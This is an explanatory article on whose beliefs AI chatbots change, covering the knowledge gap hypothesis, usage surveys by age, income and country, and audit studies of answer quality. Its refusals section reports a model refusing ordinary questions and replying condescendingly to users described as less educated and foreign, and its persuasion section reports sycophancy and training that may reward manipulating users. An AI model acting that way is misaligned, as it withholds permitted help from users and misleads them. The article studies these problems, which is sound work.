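# Whose beliefs does AI change? Differences between individuals, communities and countries

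## How can AI affect one group's beliefs differently from another's?

A language model is an AI system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which answer questions for people who differ in education, expertise, language, culture and politics. Those answers may affect what people believe, and how well they reason, differently from one group to another. Sociologists asked in 1970 whether newspapers affected groups differently.

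### Language models and epistemics

Developers usually train a language model in stages. First, the model learns from a body of text, called the training data, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve later predictions. Kelly notes in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that performance on this one task serves both to evaluate the systems and to improve them. Developers then commonly add training on human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Either stage can give a model a slant, meaning that its answers consistently lean towards one side of a question. The training data may contain far more text from that side, or the raters may prefer answers that favour it.

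Epistemics means how well a person or group forms beliefs, judged by how accurate, well reasoned and open to correction those beliefs are. The essay *AI for epistemics* defines it more loosely as "how we make sense of the world and figure out what's true". One person's epistemics depend largely on habits, such as checking a source or giving up a view when the evidence turns against it. A community's epistemics also depend on who listens to whom. According to the same essay, they depend on motivation too, and much of the task of improving them may be getting more people to try more often to understand things accurately.

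In a country, institutions also matter. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* lists how societies find new facts, produce research and forecasts, and spread information. It holds that the people who make a society's important decisions should have informed, unbiased beliefs based on as much of the available evidence as is practical. A country can fail that standard even if most of its citizens reason well, such as when a ministry relies on a bad forecast.

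### Where groups come apart

AI can affect two groups' beliefs differently because the groups differ in exposure, meaning how much they use AI, which systems they use, and what they ask about. Two people who use a chatbot equally often have different exposure if one asks about recipes and the other about vaccines.

AI systems may also give different groups different answers. A system might answer the same question differently in English and in Hindi, or treat a polished message differently from a badly spelled one. Researchers look for such differences with audit studies, in which they send a system versions of a question that differ in one feature, such as the language, and compare the answers.

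The same answer can convince one reader but not another. Statisticians call an effect heterogeneous when its size or direction differs between people or groups, and they call a trait that makes it larger or smaller, such as age or education, a moderator. Individual beliefs combine into a community's beliefs through conversation, teaching, voting and the press. The community's beliefs don't necessarily change in the same way as the average of its members' beliefs (formal models of this process come later).

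### A formula for the average shift

A rough formula links exposure, answers and response:

**average shift in a group = share who ask × slant of the answers × points moved by a fully one-sided answer**

Suppose people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The share who ask ranges from 0 to 1. Slant ranges from 0 for a balanced answer to 1 for an answer that gives only one side, and is negative if the answer leans the other way. The last term is how many points a fully one-sided answer moves its reader.

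A mildly slanted AI system can shift a group's average belief more than a strongly slanted one if more of the group ask it. Suppose a fully one-sided answer, with a slant of 1, would move a reader 10 points. If half of a group of heavy users ask a system with a slant of 0.2, the group's average shift is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.0 point. If one in ten of a group of light users ask a system with a slant of 0.8, the average shift is 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 points. However, each person who asks moves only 2 points in the heavy-user group and 8 points in the light-user group, so the worst-affected individuals are in the group with the smaller average shift.

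The ranking would also reverse if the light users were more persuadable. If a fully one-sided answer moved them 15 points, their average shift would be 1.2 points, which is larger than the heavy users' shift. An audit study measures only slant and a survey of who uses chatbots measures only exposure, so neither can establish which group's beliefs have changed more.

Multiplying averages can also mislead because the people who ask may respond differently from those who don't. If half of the heavy users would move 20 points after a fully one-sided answer and the other half would not move, the average is still 10. But the group would shift by 2.0 points, twice what the formula gives, if only the persuadable half ask, and would not shift if only the other half ask.

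The formula leaves out some effects. People who never use AI may hear its answers from a teacher, a relative or a journalist. Long-term use may also change how well a person weighs evidence, which would affect their beliefs on questions they never asked a chatbot about. A change in one belief can also change others. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses a psychological model in which beliefs form a network with evidence and with perceived norms, the things people think others do or expect. A change in a central belief affects the many beliefs connected to it, while a change in an outlying one has little further effect. Two groups could therefore each shift by one point on the same question and end up with quite different views on others.

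### Averages, gaps and variety

Discussions of AI and belief often fail to distinguish four questions: what the average effect is across everybody, how the effect differs between groups, how large the gap between the groups is afterwards, and how much diversity of belief remains. The answers can suggest different conclusions about AI's effect. The invented figures below show the percentage of correct answers on a public affairs test before and after two equally large groups start to use AI.

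| Case | Group A | Group B | Average effect | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain, A gains more | 70 → 85 | 50 → 55 | +10 | 20 → 30 |
| Both gain equally | 70 → 80 | 50 → 60 | +10 | 20 → 20 |
| Both gain, B gains more | 70 → 75 | 50 → 65 | +10 | 20 → 10 |
| A gains, B loses | 70 → 80 | 50 → 40 | 0 | 20 → 40 |

In the top row, AI made everyone more accurate but widened the gap between groups by half. If a study reported only the average, readers could not distinguish this case from the two below it. In the bottom row, they would see no effect, even though one group lost a fifth of its correct answers.

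Diversity of belief needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because a group's beliefs can become more accurate and less diverse at the same time. Suppose that 60 people in a town of 100 know the right answer to a question, and the other 40 are split evenly among eight wrong answers. After a year of asking the same chatbot, 80 have the right answer and the remaining 20 all share one wrong answer. On a question with no agreed answer, such as how far liberty should yield to equality, no gain in accuracy can offset the loss of diversity.

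### The knowledge gap hypothesis

In communication research, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien's *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (1970) proposed that as the mass media bring more information into a society, people of higher socioeconomic status, as indicated by education, acquire it faster than people of lower status, so the gap in knowledge between them tends to grow. Under this hypothesis, the gap can grow even while less educated people are also learning. The hypothesis applies mainly to science and public affairs, and excludes subjects with a special audience, such as stock prices or gardening.

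They gave five reasons to expect such a gap. Better-educated people read and understand more easily. They already know more about a topic, which helps them notice and understand news about it. They also have a wider range of people to discuss it with. They seek out more information of this kind, and people in general tend to accept and remember what fits their existing views. Finally, print carried most science and public affairs news, and it catered to the higher-status readers who used it most.

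Their most vivid evidence came from four national polls between 1949 and 1965 that asked Americans whether they expected humans to reach the moon within a few decades. The share who expected it rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, but only to 38% among people with just a grade-school education. Belief grew in both groups, but the gap between them widened. However, the polls did not measure media use, and the college-educated group included more young people in 1965 than in 1949.

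If news widens the gap, taking newspapers away should narrow it, and a newspaper strike in 1959 made it possible to test this. On an 11-item current-events quiz, college-educated residents of the town on strike outscored those with a high-school education by 0.44 items, compared with 1.08 items in a nearby town that still had its paper. The difference came mostly from the college-educated, who averaged 4.51 correct answers in the strike town and 5.46 in the other. Tichenor and colleagues called this interpretation tentative because nobody had tested the towns before the strike and the town with a newspaper was smaller and better off.

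The evidence also includes a 1968 experiment in which interviewers asked 600 residents of Minneapolis and St. Paul to read two science news stories each and then recall them. Education was expected to predict understanding best on topics that had already been heavily publicised. This was true for the second story people read. The correlation between education and understanding, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.28 for heavily publicised social science and 0.12 for less-publicised social science, with a similar but smaller difference in medicine and biology. For the first story, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Overall, the evidence is suggestive but rather patchy.

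Tichenor and colleagues thought that such gaps often persist because the media stop covering a subject before the slower group catches up. They acknowledged that television might be a "knowledge leveler", because its use depended less on education. Later studies compared different media, including *The Knowledge Gap Hypothesis Across Modality* (Boukes and Vliegenthart, 2019), which used repeated survey waves to measure how much people learned from television news, newspapers and news websites.

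Some of the five reasons may be weaker with a chatbot. A user who finds an answer too hard can ask for a plainer one, and a chatbot does not drop a topic when it stops being news. Prior knowledge may matter just as much, because a person has to know enough to ask. The larger difference is that a chatbot composes a new answer for each question, so two groups that ask about the same thing may receive different information. In 1970, every reader of a newspaper got the same article, so a gap could arise only from who read it and what they took from it.

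### Persuasion, offloading and feedback loops

AI can change more than people's knowledge. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) describe three ways AI could damage humanity's shared ability to reason soundly, form accurate beliefs and keep its sources of information reliable: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. They expect the three to amplify one another. They also think AI could do more than any earlier tool to improve this ability, though not by default.

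Their abstract treats humanity as a whole and reports no differences between groups. In *Disparities by design*, Schirmer, Walter and Horvát (2025) criticize research on science misinformation for a similar omission. Income, education and language affect both who encounters false claims and who can challenge them, but researchers often treat these factors as background variables, and much of their evidence comes from Western, educated and rich populations. Any account of how the three mechanisms affect particular groups is therefore partly inference.

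AI can change beliefs through persuasion. This includes deliberate misuse, such as political manipulation, and unintended harm, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. Personalisation, in which a system fits its message to the individual, could expose groups to different arguments, but the report describes the evidence on its power as mixed. Some studies found that it increased persuasion by about 3 percentage points, while others found little or no effect. The report also predicts that AI's influence will grow if users become more attached to these systems and rely on them more for advice. Heavy users would then be easier to persuade as well as more exposed.

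Cognitive offloading means using something outside the mind to save mental effort, for example by storing passwords on a computer. Guingrich and colleagues describe a more consequential form, belief offloading, in which a person adopts a belief because of an AI system's output, acts on it, and continues to hold it. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to the upmarket shop it suggests, and over time comes to look and feel like part of a "posh" group she would not have chosen.

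Evidence on lasting damage to skills is more limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like AI, cites a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, and offloading statistically accounted for the association. But weaker reasoners using AI more could also produce this association. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think the worry about particular skills is well grounded, but doubt that AI will erode basic cognitive abilities, which decades of training attempts have barely improved.

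How people use AI may matter more than how much they use it. TIME (2026) reported on research in which people with enough time for a task did worse if they turned to AI early, partly because they remembered less and stuck to the model's first framing. Those who thought the problem through before consulting AI engaged more deeply with opposing views. The same system could therefore weaken reasoning in a group that tends to ask AI first and broaden it in a group that tends to think first.

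Feedback loops arise when AI systems learn from text written by other AI systems or by people influenced by AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that reports news, which other systems then take in and spread. Most users rely on a few chatbots, which adds to the effect. Guingrich and colleagues point out that an update to one of these could push many people's beliefs in the same direction at once. Yang and colleagues judge that such loops already drive homogenization, a loss of variety in what people write, think or believe, and that they may later lead to fragmentation. Homogenization across a whole society would draw groups together, perhaps around a shared error, while fragmentation could make each group more uniform and move it further from the others.

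## Who gets information from AI, and from which systems?

About half of American adults use chatbots, and nearly a fifth of working-age people worldwide use generative AI tools, which produce text, images or other content. Far fewer use these tools to follow the news. Use varies widely by age, income and country, but within the United States it hardly varies by political party.

### Age, income and education

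The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% said they "ever use" an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and about a quarter use one daily. Younger adults were more likely to use chatbots: 66% of those under 30 did, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and 23% of those 65 and over. Use was also higher in upper-income families (66%) than in lower-income ones (41%). For a household of three, upper income means more than about $155,600 a year. Asian adults (70%) used chatbots more than White, Black or Hispanic adults (46% to 49%), even after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education.

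Figures by education are scarcer. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing site, cites a 2025 Brookings analysis in which 57% of American adults, and 67% of those with at least a bachelor's degree, had used generative AI for personal purposes. Higher use among college graduates fits the knowledge gap hypothesis.

In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. By 2026 that gap had almost closed, although men still use them more often. The gap between users and non-users may last longer, because two-thirds of non-users told Pew that they were unlikely to start within a year. Among non-users, 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and 45% cited distrust of their accuracy. Not knowing how to use them was a major reason for 29%, so lessons would remove a major obstacle for only a minority.

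### News, health and work

Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The institute surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, most of them countries, according to the University of Oxford. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Far more people got news from social media and video networks (54%) or television (52%) than from chatbots, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). The growth in chatbot use came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Use did not rise in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026).

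Young people and people keen on news are more likely to get news from chatbots. In the youngest age group, 17% did so, compared with 5% in the oldest. Among people extremely interested in news, 19% did, compared with 7% of those not very interested. If chatbots gave all these users equally slanted answers and the users all responded alike, the average shift in belief across the youngest age group would be more than three times as large as across the oldest.

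People who use chatbots for news probably respond to them differently from other people. In the Reuters Institute survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. People may use chatbots because they already trust them, or may come to trust them through use. Either way, the people who see the answers are the most inclined to believe them, so multiplying average use by the average effect on beliefs would understate the overall shift.

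The most common use among these users was asking follow-up questions (42%), and a third asked a chatbot whether a news source was reliable. A slant in those reliability judgements could affect which newspapers a person believes, and therefore what they believe about stories they never discussed with a chatbot.

More people use chatbots for health questions than for news. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to diagnose symptoms, and 22% used them because they were free or cheap. Graduates, people under 50 and people with high incomes were more likely to use chatbots for health. Almost half of users called the information extremely or very helpful, though this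 doesn't measure its accuracy.

Exposure to AI at work depends heavily on the industry. In August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI daily and 53% used it at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries. Six months earlier, half of employees used AI at least a few times a year, according to a Gallup survey of 23,717 people reported in Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

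Pew's list of uses has no entry for political questions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether immigration lowers wages might count this as getting news, as searching for information (which 42% of adults do with chatbots), or as neither.

### Why surveys and company logs disagree

Researchers can ask people whether they use AI, or they can count use from records that software collects automatically. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) uses anonymised records of activity on the company's own platforms to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. Microsoft adjusts these records for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices.

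The two methods produce very different results for the United States, and results also vary between surveys. The news figure for August 2025 comes from Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, which is based on a survey of 5,153 adults.

| Use in the United States | Source | Date | Who and what it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Adults who "ever use" a chatbot | 49% |
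| Any | Microsoft | January to March 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product | 31.3% |
| Work | Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Employed adults who use chatbots for work tasks | 38% |
| Work | Kemp | February 2026 | Employees who use AI in their role at least a few times a year | 50% |
| Health | Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Adults who use chatbots for "medical advice" | 20% |
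| Health | Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Adults who use chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
| News | Pew Research Center | August 2025 | Adults who get news from chatbots often, sometimes or rarely | 25% |
| News | Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Adults who answer yes to using chatbots "to get news" | 13% |

Question wording probably explains most of the differences between surveys. In August 2025, 16% of respondents said they "rarely" got news from chatbots. Six months later the question offered only yes or no, and many people who rarely did so may have chosen no. This could explain why the share getting news from chatbots seems to have halved. In health surveys, a list of eight reasons for using AI can remind people of uses they would not call medical advice, such as making sense of a lab result. Gallup asked about AI in general, not only chatbots.

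Microsoft's low figure is more surprising because it excludes people over 64, who use chatbots least. Pew's results by age imply that more than half of adults under 65 use them. Part of the difference is that people who "ever" use a chatbot may not use one in a given quarter. Microsoft must also estimate use on devices it cannot observe, and it counts only selected websites and apps. In Pew's survey, 34% of adults used a chatbot at least several times a week, close to Microsoft's figure, so Microsoft's method may mostly pick up regular users.

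Survey respondents misremember what they did, and people who agree to join a panel may differ from those who refuse. Only about 3% of the people Pew originally approached answered the February survey, and weighting the answers to match the population cannot correct for every difference. Surveys are still better than usage records for studying differences within a country, because usage records rarely include a person's education or politics. Microsoft's estimates are more useful for comparing countries, because Microsoft uses the same method for all of them.

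### Differences between countries

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), reports rates of over 70% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore, 40.6% in South Korea, 33.0% in the United States and 24.7% in Japan. The average was 28.8% in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 16.2% in the Global South.

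The gap in AI use between North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later, and Microsoft describes it as widening. But the ratio barely changed. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI at the start of that period and 1.78 times as likely at the end. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, use grew by a slightly larger percentage in the South than in the North.

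The South has a lower rate of AI use than the North but appears to have more users. The average rates for the North, the South and the world imply that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South, so roughly two-thirds of the world's AI users would live there too. A slant in answers to people in poorer countries could therefore reach more people than one limited to rich countries.

Microsoft attributes low AI use in the South to a lack of reliable electricity, internet connections and digital skills. In the South, 65.7% of people have internet access, compared with 90.1% in the North. The company also attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in South Korea and Japan to better performance in Asian languages. The evidence for this language effect is mainly timing, and Japan's national AI policies took effect over the same period.

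The estimates are weakest for some of the populations about which least is known. Where Microsoft lacks data for a country, it uses the regional average, so several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Our World in Data also warns of limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The estimates exclude children under 15 and people over 64. A developer that counts only its own chatbot's users leaves out even more people, including those who use a rival instead and those who hear the chatbot's answers from someone else.

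### Which systems people use

ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot in the United States. In Pew's February survey, 44% of adults used it, compared with 24% for Google's Gemini, 17% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok, 6% for Claude and 3% for Character.ai. Roughly nine in ten American chatbot users therefore use ChatGPT. Any slant in its answers reaches people across ages and incomes, though in different proportions.

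Pew did not ask about Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek, which matter more in countries where American ones are unavailable. As of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its chatbot in mainland China or Russia, so people there had to use other systems or get around the restriction. Microsoft has limited data from the same places, so its figures are a poor guide to how use divides between American and Chinese models worldwide.

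Many people get information from AI without using a chatbot. Six in ten American adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were unsure whether they did. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries but never use a chatbot. The true share is probably higher, because some chatbot users will not read the summaries. By March 2026, Google had introduced its AI Overviews in every market that the Reuters Institute surveyed except France, though it withholds them from some searches about breaking news. France ranks fifth in Microsoft's table of AI use, so people in a country can use chatbots heavily and still lack the most common form of AI search.

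People can also get information from AI through messaging apps. Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, and someone who tries it there may not think of it as using a chatbot. Microsoft's measure excludes AI features inside other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), so it probably misses much of this use, along with search summaries. Unlike chatbot users, people who get information in these ways have not decided to consult an AI system, so they may not think to question it.

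### Do partisans use different chatbots?

Americans choose television channels partly by politics, and they could come to choose chatbots the same way. Grok is the most likely to be chosen on this basis. It is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also runs Grokipedia, an AI-written alternative to Wikipedia. Overall, Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots (49% and 50% in Pew's February survey, counting independents who lean towards each party). Across the markets the Reuters Institute surveys, 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right used chatbots for news each week. Both figures are above average, probably because people with strong views follow the news more closely.

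Gottfried and colleagues do not report which chatbots each party's supporters use, but their totals limit how much the parties could differ. About 5% of US adults use a chatbot but not ChatGPT. Even if all of them belonged to one party, about three-quarters of that party's chatbot users would still use ChatGPT, so in early 2026 most chatbot users in both parties used it. If every Grok user leaned Republican, only about 18% of Republicans would use Grok.

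Democrats and Republicans could still differ in which systems they use for politics, or which answers they believe, without these totals showing it. A person might use ChatGPT for recipes and Grok for politics, or ask both and believe only the answer that suits their views. Pew did not ask about Grokipedia, or about Grok's replies to posts on X, which people can read without using Grok themselves. The closest evidence on trust is that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas there was no meaningful difference between the parties in 2024. A partisan gap in trust may be opening, but this question was about companies' conduct, not their chatbots' answers.

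### Will AI mostly reinforce existing habits?

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, argues that fears about AI's effect on public opinion are probably exaggerated. AI makes political content easy to produce, but people still have to see it and be moved by it. Most people follow little political news, and the preprint predicts that this will continue even when AI use is widespread, and that lasting changes in opinion across a whole population will remain difficult to achieve. AI would therefore mainly strengthen existing patterns in what people see and do. The preprint predicts larger effects from groups with few resources, which could use AI to monitor people and produce content, and from governments that control AI development, which could build their preferred narratives into it.

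Chatbots are the main news source for 1% of people, and those who use them for news tend to be people who already followed it closely. In Britain and the United States, the use of chatbots for news has stopped growing. If AI can persuade people only when they seek out political news from it, it can reach few people.

The argument is weaker if political beliefs also form outside the news. A third of American adults ask chatbots about health, and more than 40% use them to search for information. Some of those questions involve vaccines, crime or taxes, even when the person asking has no interest in politics. Search summaries reach even more people. So someone who avoids political news can still get a slanted answer on a political subject, and may have few firm opinions to help them resist it. The usage figures don't show how often this happens, because the surveys didn't count political questions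 separately.

If AI reinforces people's old habits, it would not affect everyone equally either. People who are extremely interested in news are almost three times as likely to use chatbots for it as people with little interest. If chatbots help people understand the news, the well informed will therefore gain most, and the knowledge gap could grow even if average opinion doesn't change. The preprint's exception for state control is harder to test with usage data, because Microsoft's coverage is poor in China, Russia and Iran, where governments tightly control information.

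## Do people who seem less educated or foreign get worse answers?

A chatbot's answer can depend on how a person writes and on what information the system has about them. In 2024, some models gave less accurate answers when a short biography described the user as poorly educated and foreign. Writing quality and stored personal details still affect newer models' answers, but it is less clear whether less educated users still get more false information.

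### The biography test

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3-8B. The test used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which contains science exam questions. Each question followed a biography in which the user introduced themselves, except in a control condition, where the model saw only the question.

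One biography was of Dr. Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another was of Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and liked to fix old cars. In a third, Alexei, from a Russian village, described his fishing and folk music in broken English.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than they were with no biography. On SciQ, the drop was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama 3 and not statistically significant for GPT-4. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

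Jimmy and Alexei differ from the neuroscientist in much more than schooling, so the researchers also wrote matched biographies that differed only in education and country, with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
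| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |

Claude's accuracy on SciQ fell by 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian, but by less than 4 for users with only one of those traits. GPT-4 showed no significant differences, so its earlier drop on TruthfulQA may have come from the broken English or other details in the first set of biographies. Llama 3 did worse on SciQ with any biography, even a highly educated American's, and slightly better on TruthfulQA. This pattern looks more like distraction by irrelevant text than bias against particular users.

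If the pattern seen in Claude also holds for ordinary users, chatbots could widen the knowledge gap. American graduates already use AI more than other adults, and they would also get better answers from it.

### Refusals and condescension

Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. It refused 3.01% for less educated Americans, so low education alone did not raise the rate. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. In one case, Claude would not tell a less educated Russian which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. It gave the correct answer (nuclear) when it had no biography. It also refused to answer questions about anatomy, women's health and the 9/11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or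 Russia.

Refusals counted against accuracy, so part of Claude's drop came from refusing to answer rather than answering wrongly. The two may affect beliefs differently, because a wrong answer may convince the user, while a refusal leaves them uninformed but free to look elsewhere.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and judged Claude's language condescending, patronizing or mocking in 43.74% of cases for less educated users, and in under 1% for highly educated ones. Some replies copied the user's supposed voice. When asked about beating inflation, Claude wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It seems to have treated the biography as a role to play rather than a description of the person asking. A model playing a man with little schooling would get science questions wrong, so the unusual format may explain some of the lost accuracy.

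### Possible causes

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that biased training data is partly responsible. Native English speakers tend to see non-native speakers as less intelligent, competent and trustworthy, and models learn from text that may reflect this prejudice.

They also suspect that training on human feedback is part of the cause. Raters who know little about a topic probably prefer answers that match what they already believe, whether or not it is true. A model trained on their ratings may learn to repeat misconceptions to people who seem likely to hold them. The same training might also discourage a model from answering users who seem likely to misunderstand, which would explain some refusals.

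The experiments did not test these explanations. Raters' preferences could explain errors on TruthfulQA, where many wrong answers are popular beliefs. Those preferences are a weaker explanation for Claude's largest drop, which was on science exam questions that few people have firm views about.

The paper acknowledges that its biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. The study tested only English and a few countries, involved no real users, and did not measure what anyone believed after reading the answers. *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (MIT News, February 2026) covered the work after a conference presentation in January, but the results came from the 2024 models.

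### Does the label matter more than the writing?

Real users rarely describe themselves before asking a question, but their writing may reveal something about them. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers. On tasks with a right answer, GPT-4o was correct 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native ones. Several other models showed no significant difference.

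Labels had a much larger effect on one model, Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers told it whether the writer was a native English speaker, its accuracy was 88% for native speakers and 63% for non-native ones. When they swapped the labels, accuracy was 63% for native speakers labelled as non-native and 87% for non-native speakers labelled as native, so the difference came from the label rather than the writing. Part of the drop came from the model answering English questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. Most of the participants had advanced English, so the small gap without labels may be different for people who struggle with the language.

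Stating an identity and writing in a dialect can have opposite effects on how often a model refuses. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. They almost never refused when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English and the user stated no identity. Their replies to the dialect instructions were also slightly closer to the Wikipedia text, but more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. However, the researchers wrote these instructions with a model's help, and real speakers may write differently.

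In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), real people asked a customer service agent built on GPT-4o to change orders or return goods. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained significant after controlling for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not significant. Because the tasks were shop orders, the gap is evidence of worse service but doesn't show whether some speakers also get less accurate information.

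### Writing quality in newer models

The broadest evidence on newer models concerns how well a request is written. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English several times. The translations varied in the quality of their content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) on a four-point scale. The researchers gave 5,000 of these English prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Another model rated the responses from 1 to 5, using a good translation of the original request as a guide.

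Better-written prompts generally got better responses. For each one-point improvement in a single feature of the writing, response quality was 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. If each step has the same effect, moving from the bottom of the scale to the top on one feature would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.21 points.

These scores measure overall quality on writing tasks such as drafting messages, summarizing and editing. Zhou and colleagues discuss them under the heading of correctness, but the scores don't show that less fluent users get more false facts. Part of the effect may come from missing information, because a request with vague content gives any reader less to work with. The scores also correlated only moderately (0.55) with human judges' ratings.

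Poorly organized requests with limited vocabulary also tended to get replies with the same weaknesses, although spelling mistakes in a request did not lead to many in the reply. Someone who asks for help with a job application because their English is poor may therefore get a weaker application than a fluent writer would. The researchers scored only first replies, and this person could ask for improvements, but that takes time and requires them to notice the problem.

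### Do stored profiles make answers worse?

Many chatbots can store information about a user and draw on it in later conversations. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding, with and without a stored user profile. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy. Since the question is about Kevin, the user's background should not affect the answer. They removed nine of the 42 questions because human reviewers thought the answers might reasonably depend on a person's background.

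Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% when the user was wealthy and well connected, and 77.4% when the user was disadvantaged. Having a profile at all lowered its score much more than the user's social position did. On the 33 remaining questions, the 2.7-point gap between the two kinds of user amounts to less than one question on average. DeepSeek-R1 had a larger gap, scoring 81.6% for advantaged users and 76.6% for disadvantaged ones. Of the 15 models, six did significantly better for advantaged users, one did better for disadvantaged users, and eight showed no significant difference. The effects of gender, religion and age also varied in direction from model to model.

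Personal details seem to matter less when a user states a factual error. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, put 999 philosophy and law questions to nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the user claiming to believe strongly in a wrong answer each time. In philosophy, this claim lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points without a user profile and 15 with one. Adding a profile did not significantly change how often eight of the nine models agreed with the error in philosophy, or how often seven of the nine did in law.

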